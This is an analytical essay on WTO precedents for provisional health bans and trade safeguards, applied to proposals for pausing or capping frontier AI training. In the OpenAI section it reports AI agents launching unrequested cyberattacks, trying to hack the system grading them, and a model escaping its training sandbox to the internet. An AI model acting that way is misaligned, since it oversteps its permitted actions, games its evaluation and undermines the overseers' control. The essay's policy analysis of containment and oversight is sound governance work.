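The EU banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. It lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998 because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The United States and Canada then retaliated with higher duties on European goods. The EU commissioned 17 studies and in 2003 adopted a new directive, which kept a definitive ban for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and made the ban provisional for the other five. The same meat remained banned, but the EU now relied on Article 5.7 to justify the ban for those five hormones.

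The United States pointed out that in the first case the EU had called the evidence on these five hormones sufficient for a risk assessment. An international expert committee on food additives had also assessed them. A panel agreed in 2008 that the evidence was still sufficient. It held that where international standards exist, the evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence challenged the fundamentals of existing knowledge.

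The Appellate Body rejected that test in its October 2008 report because the test came close to requiring a scientific revolution. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. But the Appellate Body also held that evidence is not insufficient merely because experts disagree or because more research is possible, as it always is.

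One of the disputed studies shows how hard this is to apply. In 1994 researchers used a test 100 times more sensitive than the usual ones and found much less natural oestradiol in young children than earlier tests had. If children produce less of the hormone, a given amount from meat might affect them more. But other scientists had not yet validated the test, and it measured oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban. The panel gave the study little weight. The Appellate Body thought the panel had applied too strict a standard and should have explored whether the finding was relevant to those five hormones.

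The Appellate Body described the insufficiency of evidence as "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one". When a government acts, it should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and say how it intends to fill them. In an emergency it may act on limited information, and a panel should take the emergency into account when judging the government's later research and review.

The case ended without a decision on whether the provisional ban was lawful, because the Appellate Body found too many errors in the panel's work and too much dispute about the facts to decide the question itself. By then the ban was about five years old, and nobody had ruled on whether the EU was reviewing it quickly enough. Under the ruling, a government can also return to Article 5.7 when new evidence casts doubt on an earlier assessment, without a waiting period like the one that follows a safeguard.

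### The European halt on genetically modified crops

EU law required companies to get approval before selling a genetically modified crop in Europe. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2003, according to ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that this amounted to a moratorium. In *European Communities* (2009), Howse and Horn describe the alleged moratorium as a decision to stop approvals until governments had agreed on a stricter system and put it in place, so it had no fixed end date.

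The panel found that the EU had halted approvals, though the EU had never formally adopted a halt and denied that one existed. A group of five member states, the European Commission or both had held up every pending application, according to a summary on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties. The panel dated the halt from June 1999 to August 2003. The end date is when the WTO established the panel, not when approvals resumed.

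The panel then found that the EU had postponed its final decisions on the crops, and that this was a choice about procedure. The halt was therefore not itself a sanitary measure, so the rules on scientific evidence did not apply, and the EU did not have to justify it with a risk assessment or under Article 5.7. The halt was instead subject to Article 8 and Annex C of the SPS Agreement, which require governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

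This is why the panel did not need to rule on whether the crops were safe. An authority that leaves an application undecided for four years has delayed it, whether or not the crop is safe. The complaining countries had challenged only the EU's failure to apply its approval law, not the law itself. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* noted that the ruling left the EU free to assess each crop before approving it.

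Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, explain that the panel defined undue delay as an "unjustifiable loss of time" and cared more about the reason for a delay than its length. It considered two possible justifications:

- **The existing law was inadequate.** The EU was preparing new rules on labelling and traceability. The panel answered that those rules were not yet law, and that the EU could have approved crops on similar conditions in the meantime.
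- **The science was still developing.** The panel accepted that an authority may be cautious and take the time it reasonably needs. But if caution could excuse any delay, the duty to avoid delay would mean nothing. Uncertain science also does not stop an authority from reaching a decision.

The second answer matters because Article 5.7 already provides for uncertainty. A government with some evidence of a risk can refuse a crop provisionally, but it must then do research and review the refusal. It would avoid both duties if it postponed its decision instead.

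The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products the complaining countries had named, according to the WTO (2006). One of the exceptions was a potato for which an application had been pending for more than seven years. The complaining countries had not proved that this delay was unjustified, although it was longer than the whole moratorium.

Sungjoon Cho, in *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), called the ruling politically savvy but legally ambivalent. He argued that a moratorium is in substance an import ban. The panel had classified the EU's approval law as a sanitary measure, and the halt was how the EU applied that law. Cho is right about the effect on exporters, who can sell neither a banned crop nor one awaiting approval. But the EU had avoided deciding, and the panel's approach fitted that. The approach also produced a sensible remedy, because the EU could comply by deciding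 each application, including by refusing it based on evidence.

### National bans on approved crops

The panel did apply the evidence rules to several member states' bans on crops the EU had already approved. EU law called these bans "safeguard measures", though they were unrelated to the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards. The EU defended them as provisional under Article 5.7.

The panel disagreed because scientists had already assessed these crops at the European level and reached favourable conclusions. Evidence that was sufficient for those assessments was not insufficient under Article 5.7. The EU argued that a cautious legislator might need better evidence than others. The panel replied that a risk assessment is still a risk assessment even if a particular government finds it imprecise.

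The hormones appeal two years later made this part of the ruling look less secure. The Appellate Body held that an existing risk assessment is evidence that the science is sufficient but does not prove it, and that a government's chosen level of protection can affect what its own assessment has to cover. The member states might still have lost, because they would have had to identify specific gaps in the European assessments.

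The ruling came 37 months after the WTO established the panel, partly because the parties kept asking for more time and the panel consulted scientific experts. In December 2006, a month after WTO members adopted the ruling, only four of the 25 EU governments supported a Commission proposal to make Austria lift its bans on two kinds of maize. The EU did resume approvals, authorising 34 genetically modified products between the panel's establishment and December 2010, but the United States complained that there had been none since August 2010, according to the WTO (2010).

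### A fixed maximum or a duty to review

| | Safeguard measure | Provisional health measure |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The first day of the restriction, including any provisional period | Adoption of the measure, or January 1995 for older ones |
| What the government needs at the start | Proof that increased imports cause or threaten serious injury | Some evidence of a risk, but too little to assess it |
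| Who must produce evidence later | The investigating authority, if it wants an extension | The government, which must keep seeking information; a country that complains must show that it broke the rules |
| Loosening | At regular intervals | No schedule, but the measure may not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires |
| What ends it | The end of the first period without an extension, or the eighth year | A review that finds the measure unjustified, or a lost dispute |
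| Afterwards | A waiting period | No waiting period; a full risk assessment can make the measure permanent |

A government cannot extend a measure beyond a fixed maximum, whatever its reasons. The European steel safeguard had to end in 2026 even though the Commission expected overcapacity to continue, and the EU needed another legal basis to keep restricting steel imports. If the safeguard had been subject to a duty to review instead of a fixed maximum, that expectation, supported by some evidence, would have been a reason to continue it.

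The drawback of a fixed maximum is that it ends justified restrictions as well as unjustified ones. Suppose research on the toxin in the nuts is still inconclusive after eight years. Lifting the ban would be worth $20 million a year to buyers and exporters, but would cause $500 million a year in harm if the toxin is dangerous. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the expected harm is $50 million a year and the ban should stay, but at 2 per cent it is only $10 million and the ban should go. An eight-year limit would end the ban in both cases, whereas a good review would end it only at 2 per cent. A review could also end the ban in its second year if the toxin turned out to be harmless.

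That depends on who makes the estimate. In this example the ban is worth keeping if the chance of danger is above 4 per cent. A ministry that wants to protect domestic nut growers only has to report 5 per cent instead of 2, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Even an honest ministry can prolong the ban by commissioning a slow study and then another to answer questions raised by the first. Article 5.7 sets no deadline for finishing, and no outside body checks unless another country brings a dispute. Japan's tests had been in place for almost half a century before another country brought a dispute over them.

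A fixed date for each review, like those for anti-dumping duties and safeguard extensions, would limit the drift. Under such a rule, a government could keep a health ban while the evidence remained thin, provided it showed every few years what research it had done. If it missed the date, the ban would end. The lapse in India's steel duty seems to have done little harm, but a similar lapse in a ban on poisonous food could do much more.

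## Proposals to restrict frontier AI training for a limited time

The Agreement on Safeguards sets a maximum duration for trade restrictions. Proposals to restrict frontier training, the training of AI models at least as capable as the strongest existing ones, have mostly set a minimum duration or a condition for ending the restriction. In 2026, two leading companies also restricted their own training.

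### What a restriction would cover

A company trains a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. A restriction can apply to either stage, or to how the company uses the finished model, for example to help build the next one.

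A restriction aimed only at the frontier needs a threshold, which could be based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A regulator can set a compute ceiling before a run begins and, at least in principle, check it by tracking chips. But developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A ceiling at that level would have allowed those runs.

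The alternative is to set the threshold by capability, which is closer to what people are worried about. But a developer can't measure a model's capabilities until after training, so the rule has to rely on a forecast or stop a training run partway.

A company can halt its own training, but its competitors may continue. Several companies could stop together. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A government can bind every company in its territory, and a treaty can bind several governments. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

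### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter asked for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. The letter also said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect products already on the market.

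The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and set no maximum. It also said that labs should develop more powerful systems only once there was confidence that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. A company could have read this as a request to stop until September 2023 or until that confidence existed.

The leading companies continued to train larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

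Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so studying them would not have taught researchers much about controlling models that could. He believes this has changed, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would now greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the value of a six-month pause depends heavily on when it begins.

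### Prohibitions that end on a condition

The institute's next large appeal, in October 2025, no longer specified a number of months. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the prohibition should last at least until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

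Strictly read, the two conditions are necessary for lifting the prohibition but not sufficient. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether they had been met. If seven in ten AI researchers thought superintelligence could be built safely, people could still disagree about whether that was a broad consensus, given the remaining three. A law or treaty would have to settle this, though it would be unfair to expect that of a single sentence.

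A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under Article I, each party undertakes not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". It must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent development in countries that have not joined. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members would cap the compute used in training runs, track AI chips to verify the cap, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People would keep access to existing safe applications.

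The researchers want this halt to last until AI development can proceed without the risks they describe, and Article I contains no end date. They argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and a fixed expiry date seems hard to reconcile with that view.

They compare their draft with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which they say aims to contain an existing threat, whereas theirs is meant to prevent one from arising. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes some of its principles from the same treaty and from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear treaty entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

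Other proposals borrow from other fields. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, and Amodei cites this as a precedent for giving outside evaluators employee-level access to AI companies. OpenAI takes the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of these proposals seems to have been modeled on trade law, with its maximum periods and escape clauses.

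### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system grading them. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several restrictions the company had placed on itself, with different rules for ending them.

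| What OpenAI stopped | When it could resume |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | One workload at a time, once staff had worked out whether it was safe; some needed changes first |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks, which OpenAI used to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring |
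| The largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | After smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended; no date |

Only the reinforcement learning pause had a stated length, two weeks. OpenAI reported the pause in the past tense, so two weeks may be how long the work took rather than a limit the company set beforehand.

The same document contains a much shorter deadline. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike the time limit on a safeguard measure, this deadline starts a restriction rather than ending one.

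A more general pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where it was being trained, and gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

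The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the rules that have applied since. Frontier training has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures address the kind of failure that led to the pause, so OpenAI presumably resumed training once enough of them were in place. But OpenAI chose the conditions and judged whether it had met them. That let it act much faster than a government could have, and it could relax the conditions just as fast if a competitor pulled ahead. The company later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

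### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

Amodei announced two restrictions on Anthropic at the end of November. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment work. It would wait longer if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

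In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a longer version of this wait, required by law. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

Amodei's "waiting period" is the time during which the restriction applies, whereas the waiting period after a trade safeguard is the time during which the restriction is forbidden. Of all these proposals, his comes closest to a fixed time limit, because the wait starts with each new model and ends automatically. However, it restricts what a company does with a finished model and does not stop the company from training another. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, but he considers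 a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. His estimate for the six-week postponement of pretraining is that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

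These figures are medians from one group's model, with wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The contrast between the measures is more informative than the exact figures. Anthropic's research continued while pretraining was on hold, so the run could presumably start with better methods than it could have six weeks earlier. A restriction that lasts weeks can therefore delay the capabilities it targets by only days.

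Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China's leadership was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. The pause would end when the negotiations did, even if AI was not yet safe.

Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how much time is needed. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

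### Limits that move as safeguards improve

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. AI labs would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward that idea the week before, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

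Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in eight, the loss falls to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The labs might agree, for example, not to pretrain any model that scores below 8 until they could reliably monitor the models they already had.

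Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that ignored the limit. The proposal specifies only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

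That is fair if nobody has specified a number. With a number, such a limit could be stricter than any pause of fixed length, because it would stay in place until the labs showed adequate safeguards. It could also end within a week if they convinced whoever was checking.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's loss figures, which labs rarely share, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his three reasons.

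Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A lab could also cheat easily by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Honest labs, too, would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover, much as governments turned to export restraints when formal safeguards were inconvenient. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and there is evidence that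 faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: the model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. An agency that saw AI research accelerating could, for instance, use its discretion to lengthen the wait.

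## Whether the safeguard limits suit AI training

A government that halts frontier training could copy the safeguard rules directly, from the 200-day provisional period to the eight-year maximum. The argument for doing this has five premises:

1. Emergency restrictions without an end date tend to persist.
2. The safeguard limits do end restrictions.
3. States would accept a training restriction sooner if they were sure it would end.
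4. An authority can test the need for the restriction at each extension, as it tests injury to an industry.
5. If the restriction lapses too early, governments can repair the damage.

Experience with tariffs supports the claims about persistence and expiry fairly well. The argument for a fixed maximum duration depends on the claim about repairable damage, which is the weakest of the five.

### Emergency restrictions tend to persist

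Under the old GATT, which set no time limit, 37 per cent of emergency trade measures lasted more than five years, and the temporary textile arrangements lasted 33 years. But most trade restrictions make money for an industry, which can spend some of it on keeping them, as tile makers can with a tariff. An AI company gains nothing obvious from a ban on training its next model, and its investors and customers will probably want the ban lifted too. A training halt may therefore be more likely to end too early than too late. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 never began, and OpenAI's general pause in September 2026 lasted eleven days.

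But a long halt would create its own beneficiaries. If three companies had the best models when it began and a fourth was a few months from overtaking them, the three would keep their customers for as long as the halt lasted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects developers to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting a restriction, whatever its intent, but adds that others might spend money to keep it after development had become safe. The agency in charge would also have a reason to be slow to lift the halt, since people would be much less likely to blame it for preventing the discovery of a drug than for allowing a disaster.

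Restrictions on AI could last too long, but lawmakers can't know in advance whether that will be the problem. A maximum duration protects only against that risk.

### The limits do end restrictions

The American solar tariff and the European and British steel safeguards all ended on time in 2026, without an international body having to order it. However, higher duties replaced both steel safeguards the next day, so steel imports stayed restricted.

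Once a training halt had reached its maximum length, a government could replace it with other measures. It could ration chips, refuse permits for data centres, or require a training licence and never grant one. A rule that copied the maximum without defining which measures it covers would have the same gap that Article 11.1(c) leaves in the Agreement on Safeguards.

Still, changing the legal basis takes a government some effort, and that change may be what a time limit should bring about. The EU needed a new law to replace its steel safeguard, and it had to negotiate with its suppliers. If a training halt expired and legislators then voted for ten years of licensing, the limit would have moved the decision from an agency with emergency powers to an elected body. That would satisfy people who worry about unchecked agencies, but it would do little for a company that had planned to resume training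 on the expiry date.

### States would accept a restriction sooner if it were sure to end

Governments signed trade agreements more readily because they could escape from them, and the same reasoning could apply to a treaty limiting AI. Finke surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, START, had a 15-year term with five-year extensions, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about 14 years. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, but governments could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests. The United States used that right to leave the missile treaty in 2002. States seem to want a way out, but a right to withdraw can provide one without an end date.

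An end date can also undermine the agreement while it lasts. Finke points out that developers who are confident a halt won't be renewed can spend its final months preparing for a larger effort afterwards. The renewal conference would give opponents of the halt an obvious occasion to lobby against it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models another difficulty, which grows over time. Two rival countries pause frontier AI together, and if either cheats, the other needs time to notice and respond. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier faster with each month that passes. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheats after two years.

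As that window shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. At 18.9 months into the pause, the window falls below 6.89 months, and monitoring starts to cost more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would never have been worth signing.

Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and the results depend on assumed national payoffs. The mechanism is still plausible. It counts in favour of short terms, because a state can more easily promise restraint for a year, while it can still respond to cheating, than for a period over which its ability to respond will shrink. It counts against a first term of four years unless the treaty also slows the growth in chips or makes monitoring much cheaper.

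A guaranteed end would discourage the most worried governments from joining. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a four-year halt would end with 256 times as much compute available as when it began. A government that feared losing control of AI might reasonably prefer no treaty to one that promised a restart with that much more compute, or would insist on a treaty that lasted until the danger had passed. The premise holds best for governments that think the risk is real but temporary.

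### The need can be tested at each extension

To find injury, a trade authority must evaluate factors "of an objective and quantifiable nature", such as sales, profits and employment, which show what has already happened to an industry. A training halt is meant to prevent future harm, which may have no precedent. The nearest equivalent in the safeguard rules is a threat of serious injury, which must be "clearly imminent". Under Article 4.1(b) of the WTO agreement, an authority may not base a finding of threat on "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility".

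The European Commission failed to satisfy that article over steel, even though it had years of customs data. An AI agency that put the chance of losing control of the next generation of models at 5 per cent would very likely fail too, since 5 per cent is arguably a remote possibility. Yet that figure would be alarming for almost any other technology, so the legal standard for tariffs demands too much certainty for AI training.

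Measuring the models is also difficult. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that an agent's measured capability depends on how much compute the testers let it use. An agency could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous by raising or lowering that limit. Finke describes a system that well-paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on without any of them getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people got harmful output on all ten within five days.

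The agency would also depend on the companies for its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty, even with a cooperative developer. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An agency deciding on an extension would face a harder question, because it would have to predict what companies would do if the halt ended.

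Trade authorities also make predictions of this kind from imperfect evidence. If such evidence is good enough for extending a tariff, it is hard to see why a training halt should require better evidence.

AI companies could also provide more evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Besides asking how dangerous the next model would be, an agency could ask whether developers can detect and stop misbehaviour in their existing models. Researchers can study those models during a halt.

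The need for a halt can therefore be tested to some degree, but the test would have to change. Article 7.2 allows an extension only if the industry still needs protection and is adjusting. The direct equivalent would allow a halt to continue only while safety research was making progress. A developer that wanted to resume training could then neglect its safety research, and the halt would have to end because nobody had made the models safer. Denying an extension to tile makers that fail to adjust punishes the tile makers, but ending a halt for lack of progress would put the public at risk. Progress on safety should instead be a reason to lift the restriction early.

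### An early lapse does repairable damage

Indian steelmakers seem to have suffered little when their safeguard duty lapsed. If a mill had closed, the government could have supported the workers, and someone could have built another mill. This would have been expensive, and some workers might never have earned as much again, but the country would have kept its ability to make steel.

A model that a company trains during a lapse still exists when the halt resumes. Thieves can copy its weights, and employees can take what they learned to a competitor. If the developers have lost control of the model, a second halt comes too late. The harm also depends on when the lapse happens. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Three quarters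 of the total hazard falls in roughly the last three months, so a three-month lapse that might do little harm early on could expose the world to most of the danger if it came later.

One objection is that a halt can also do irreparable damage. Amodei, who wants slower progress, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If faster AI would bring forward such cures, more people would die with each additional year of restriction, and speeding up later wouldn't bring them back. This is a good reason to take the harm from delay seriously and to end a restriction once the evidence no longer supports it, but it doesn't make the effects of an early lapse repairable.

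Whether a fixed maximum suits a halt in AI training depends on the halt's purpose. If a government stopped training because it feared a few months of job losses or a wave of ordinary cyberattacks, a fixed maximum might be tolerable, since the government could respond to the harm afterwards. But most proposals for a halt are motivated by the risk of losing control of AI, and a government probably couldn't respond to that after it happened.

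### A fixed compute limit loosens by itself

The easiest training restriction to write is a ceiling on the number of operations in a run. A fixed ceiling gets weaker as algorithms improve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. It places 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and models capability as *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is the training compute, *k* is the gain from using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. In three families of Meta's Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

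At sixfold growth a year, the growth factor is 6^(200/365), or about 2.7, over 200 days and 6⁴, or 1,296, over four years. The table also shows the slower rate of threefold a year that an earlier study estimated.

| Time since the limit began | Fall in compute needed, at threefold a year | Fall in compute needed, at sixfold a year | Operations needed for what first took 10²⁶, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
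| 200 days | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| One year | 3 times | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Four years | 81 times | 1,296 times | 7.7 × 10²² |
| Eight years | 6,561 times | 1.7 million times | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2027, and training efficiency improves sixfold a year. By the end of 2030, a developer training at that limit could produce a model that would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations in 2027. The unchanged limit would be 1,296 times looser in effect. To hold capability steady, the government would have to keep lowering it. The government would also have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes.

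These figures illustrate how fast the effect compounds and are not forecasts. The Ho study's estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The eight-year figure is especially hard to believe, because it would mean training a model equal to a 2027 frontier model with only about one and a half times the compute used in the experiments for the original 2017 Transformer paper.

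A halt would probably slow improvements in training efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new techniques. Most of the newer techniques helped only modestly. The big gain came from switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it grew with scale. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In their reconstruction, the Transformer and one other scale-dependent change account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains, measured in logarithms. If much of the progress comes from using better designs at larger scale, a ceiling on scale should slow it. But their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations.

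Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more pessimistic, concluding that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and worked out how much compute their inventors had reported using. About half would have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. His compute figures leave out failed experiments and the larger runs that confirmed a technique worked at scale, so they understate how much compute the research used.

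Both findings can be true. Under a ceiling, researchers could still invent many new techniques, but some would be worth less at the permitted scale. Progress would continue, but at less than sixfold a year. Even at twofold a year, the limit would be 16 times looser after four years.

AI could push the rate back up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has suggested that regulation of large developers should start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. If progress is sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses the problem by also restricting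 research, and it lets companies do medium-sized training runs only with approved methods.

Article 7.4 requires a trade ministry to loosen a tariff deliberately, on a timetable, but a compute ceiling starts loosening by itself on its first day, when the agency knows least about the danger, and at a rate that nobody chose.

### Exceptions and promises

Trade safeguards and restrictions on AI training differ most in what governments have promised each other. A safeguard is an exception to a promise of open markets, and the eight-year limit protects the exporters who relied on that promise. In a treaty on AI, the restriction may itself be the promise, with each country holding back because the others do. An expiry date would release all of them at once, including any that had been preparing for it.

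The safeguard rules fit such a treaty better if they govern temporary permission to train. Suppose the parties have agreed on a compute ceiling, and a country outside the treaty starts building a data centre that could match their best models. Finke would let a party withdraw with four months' notice in this case, partly because the fastest data centre so far took about four months to build. A less drastic clause could let the party exceed the ceiling for up to 200 days if it published its evidence and gave the others something in return, such as access to the resulting model. It would then have to return to the ceiling and wait at least two years before exceeding it again. A maximum and a waiting period make sense here because they protect the countries that stayed within the ceiling. The danger is that 200 days above the ceiling might be enough to build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

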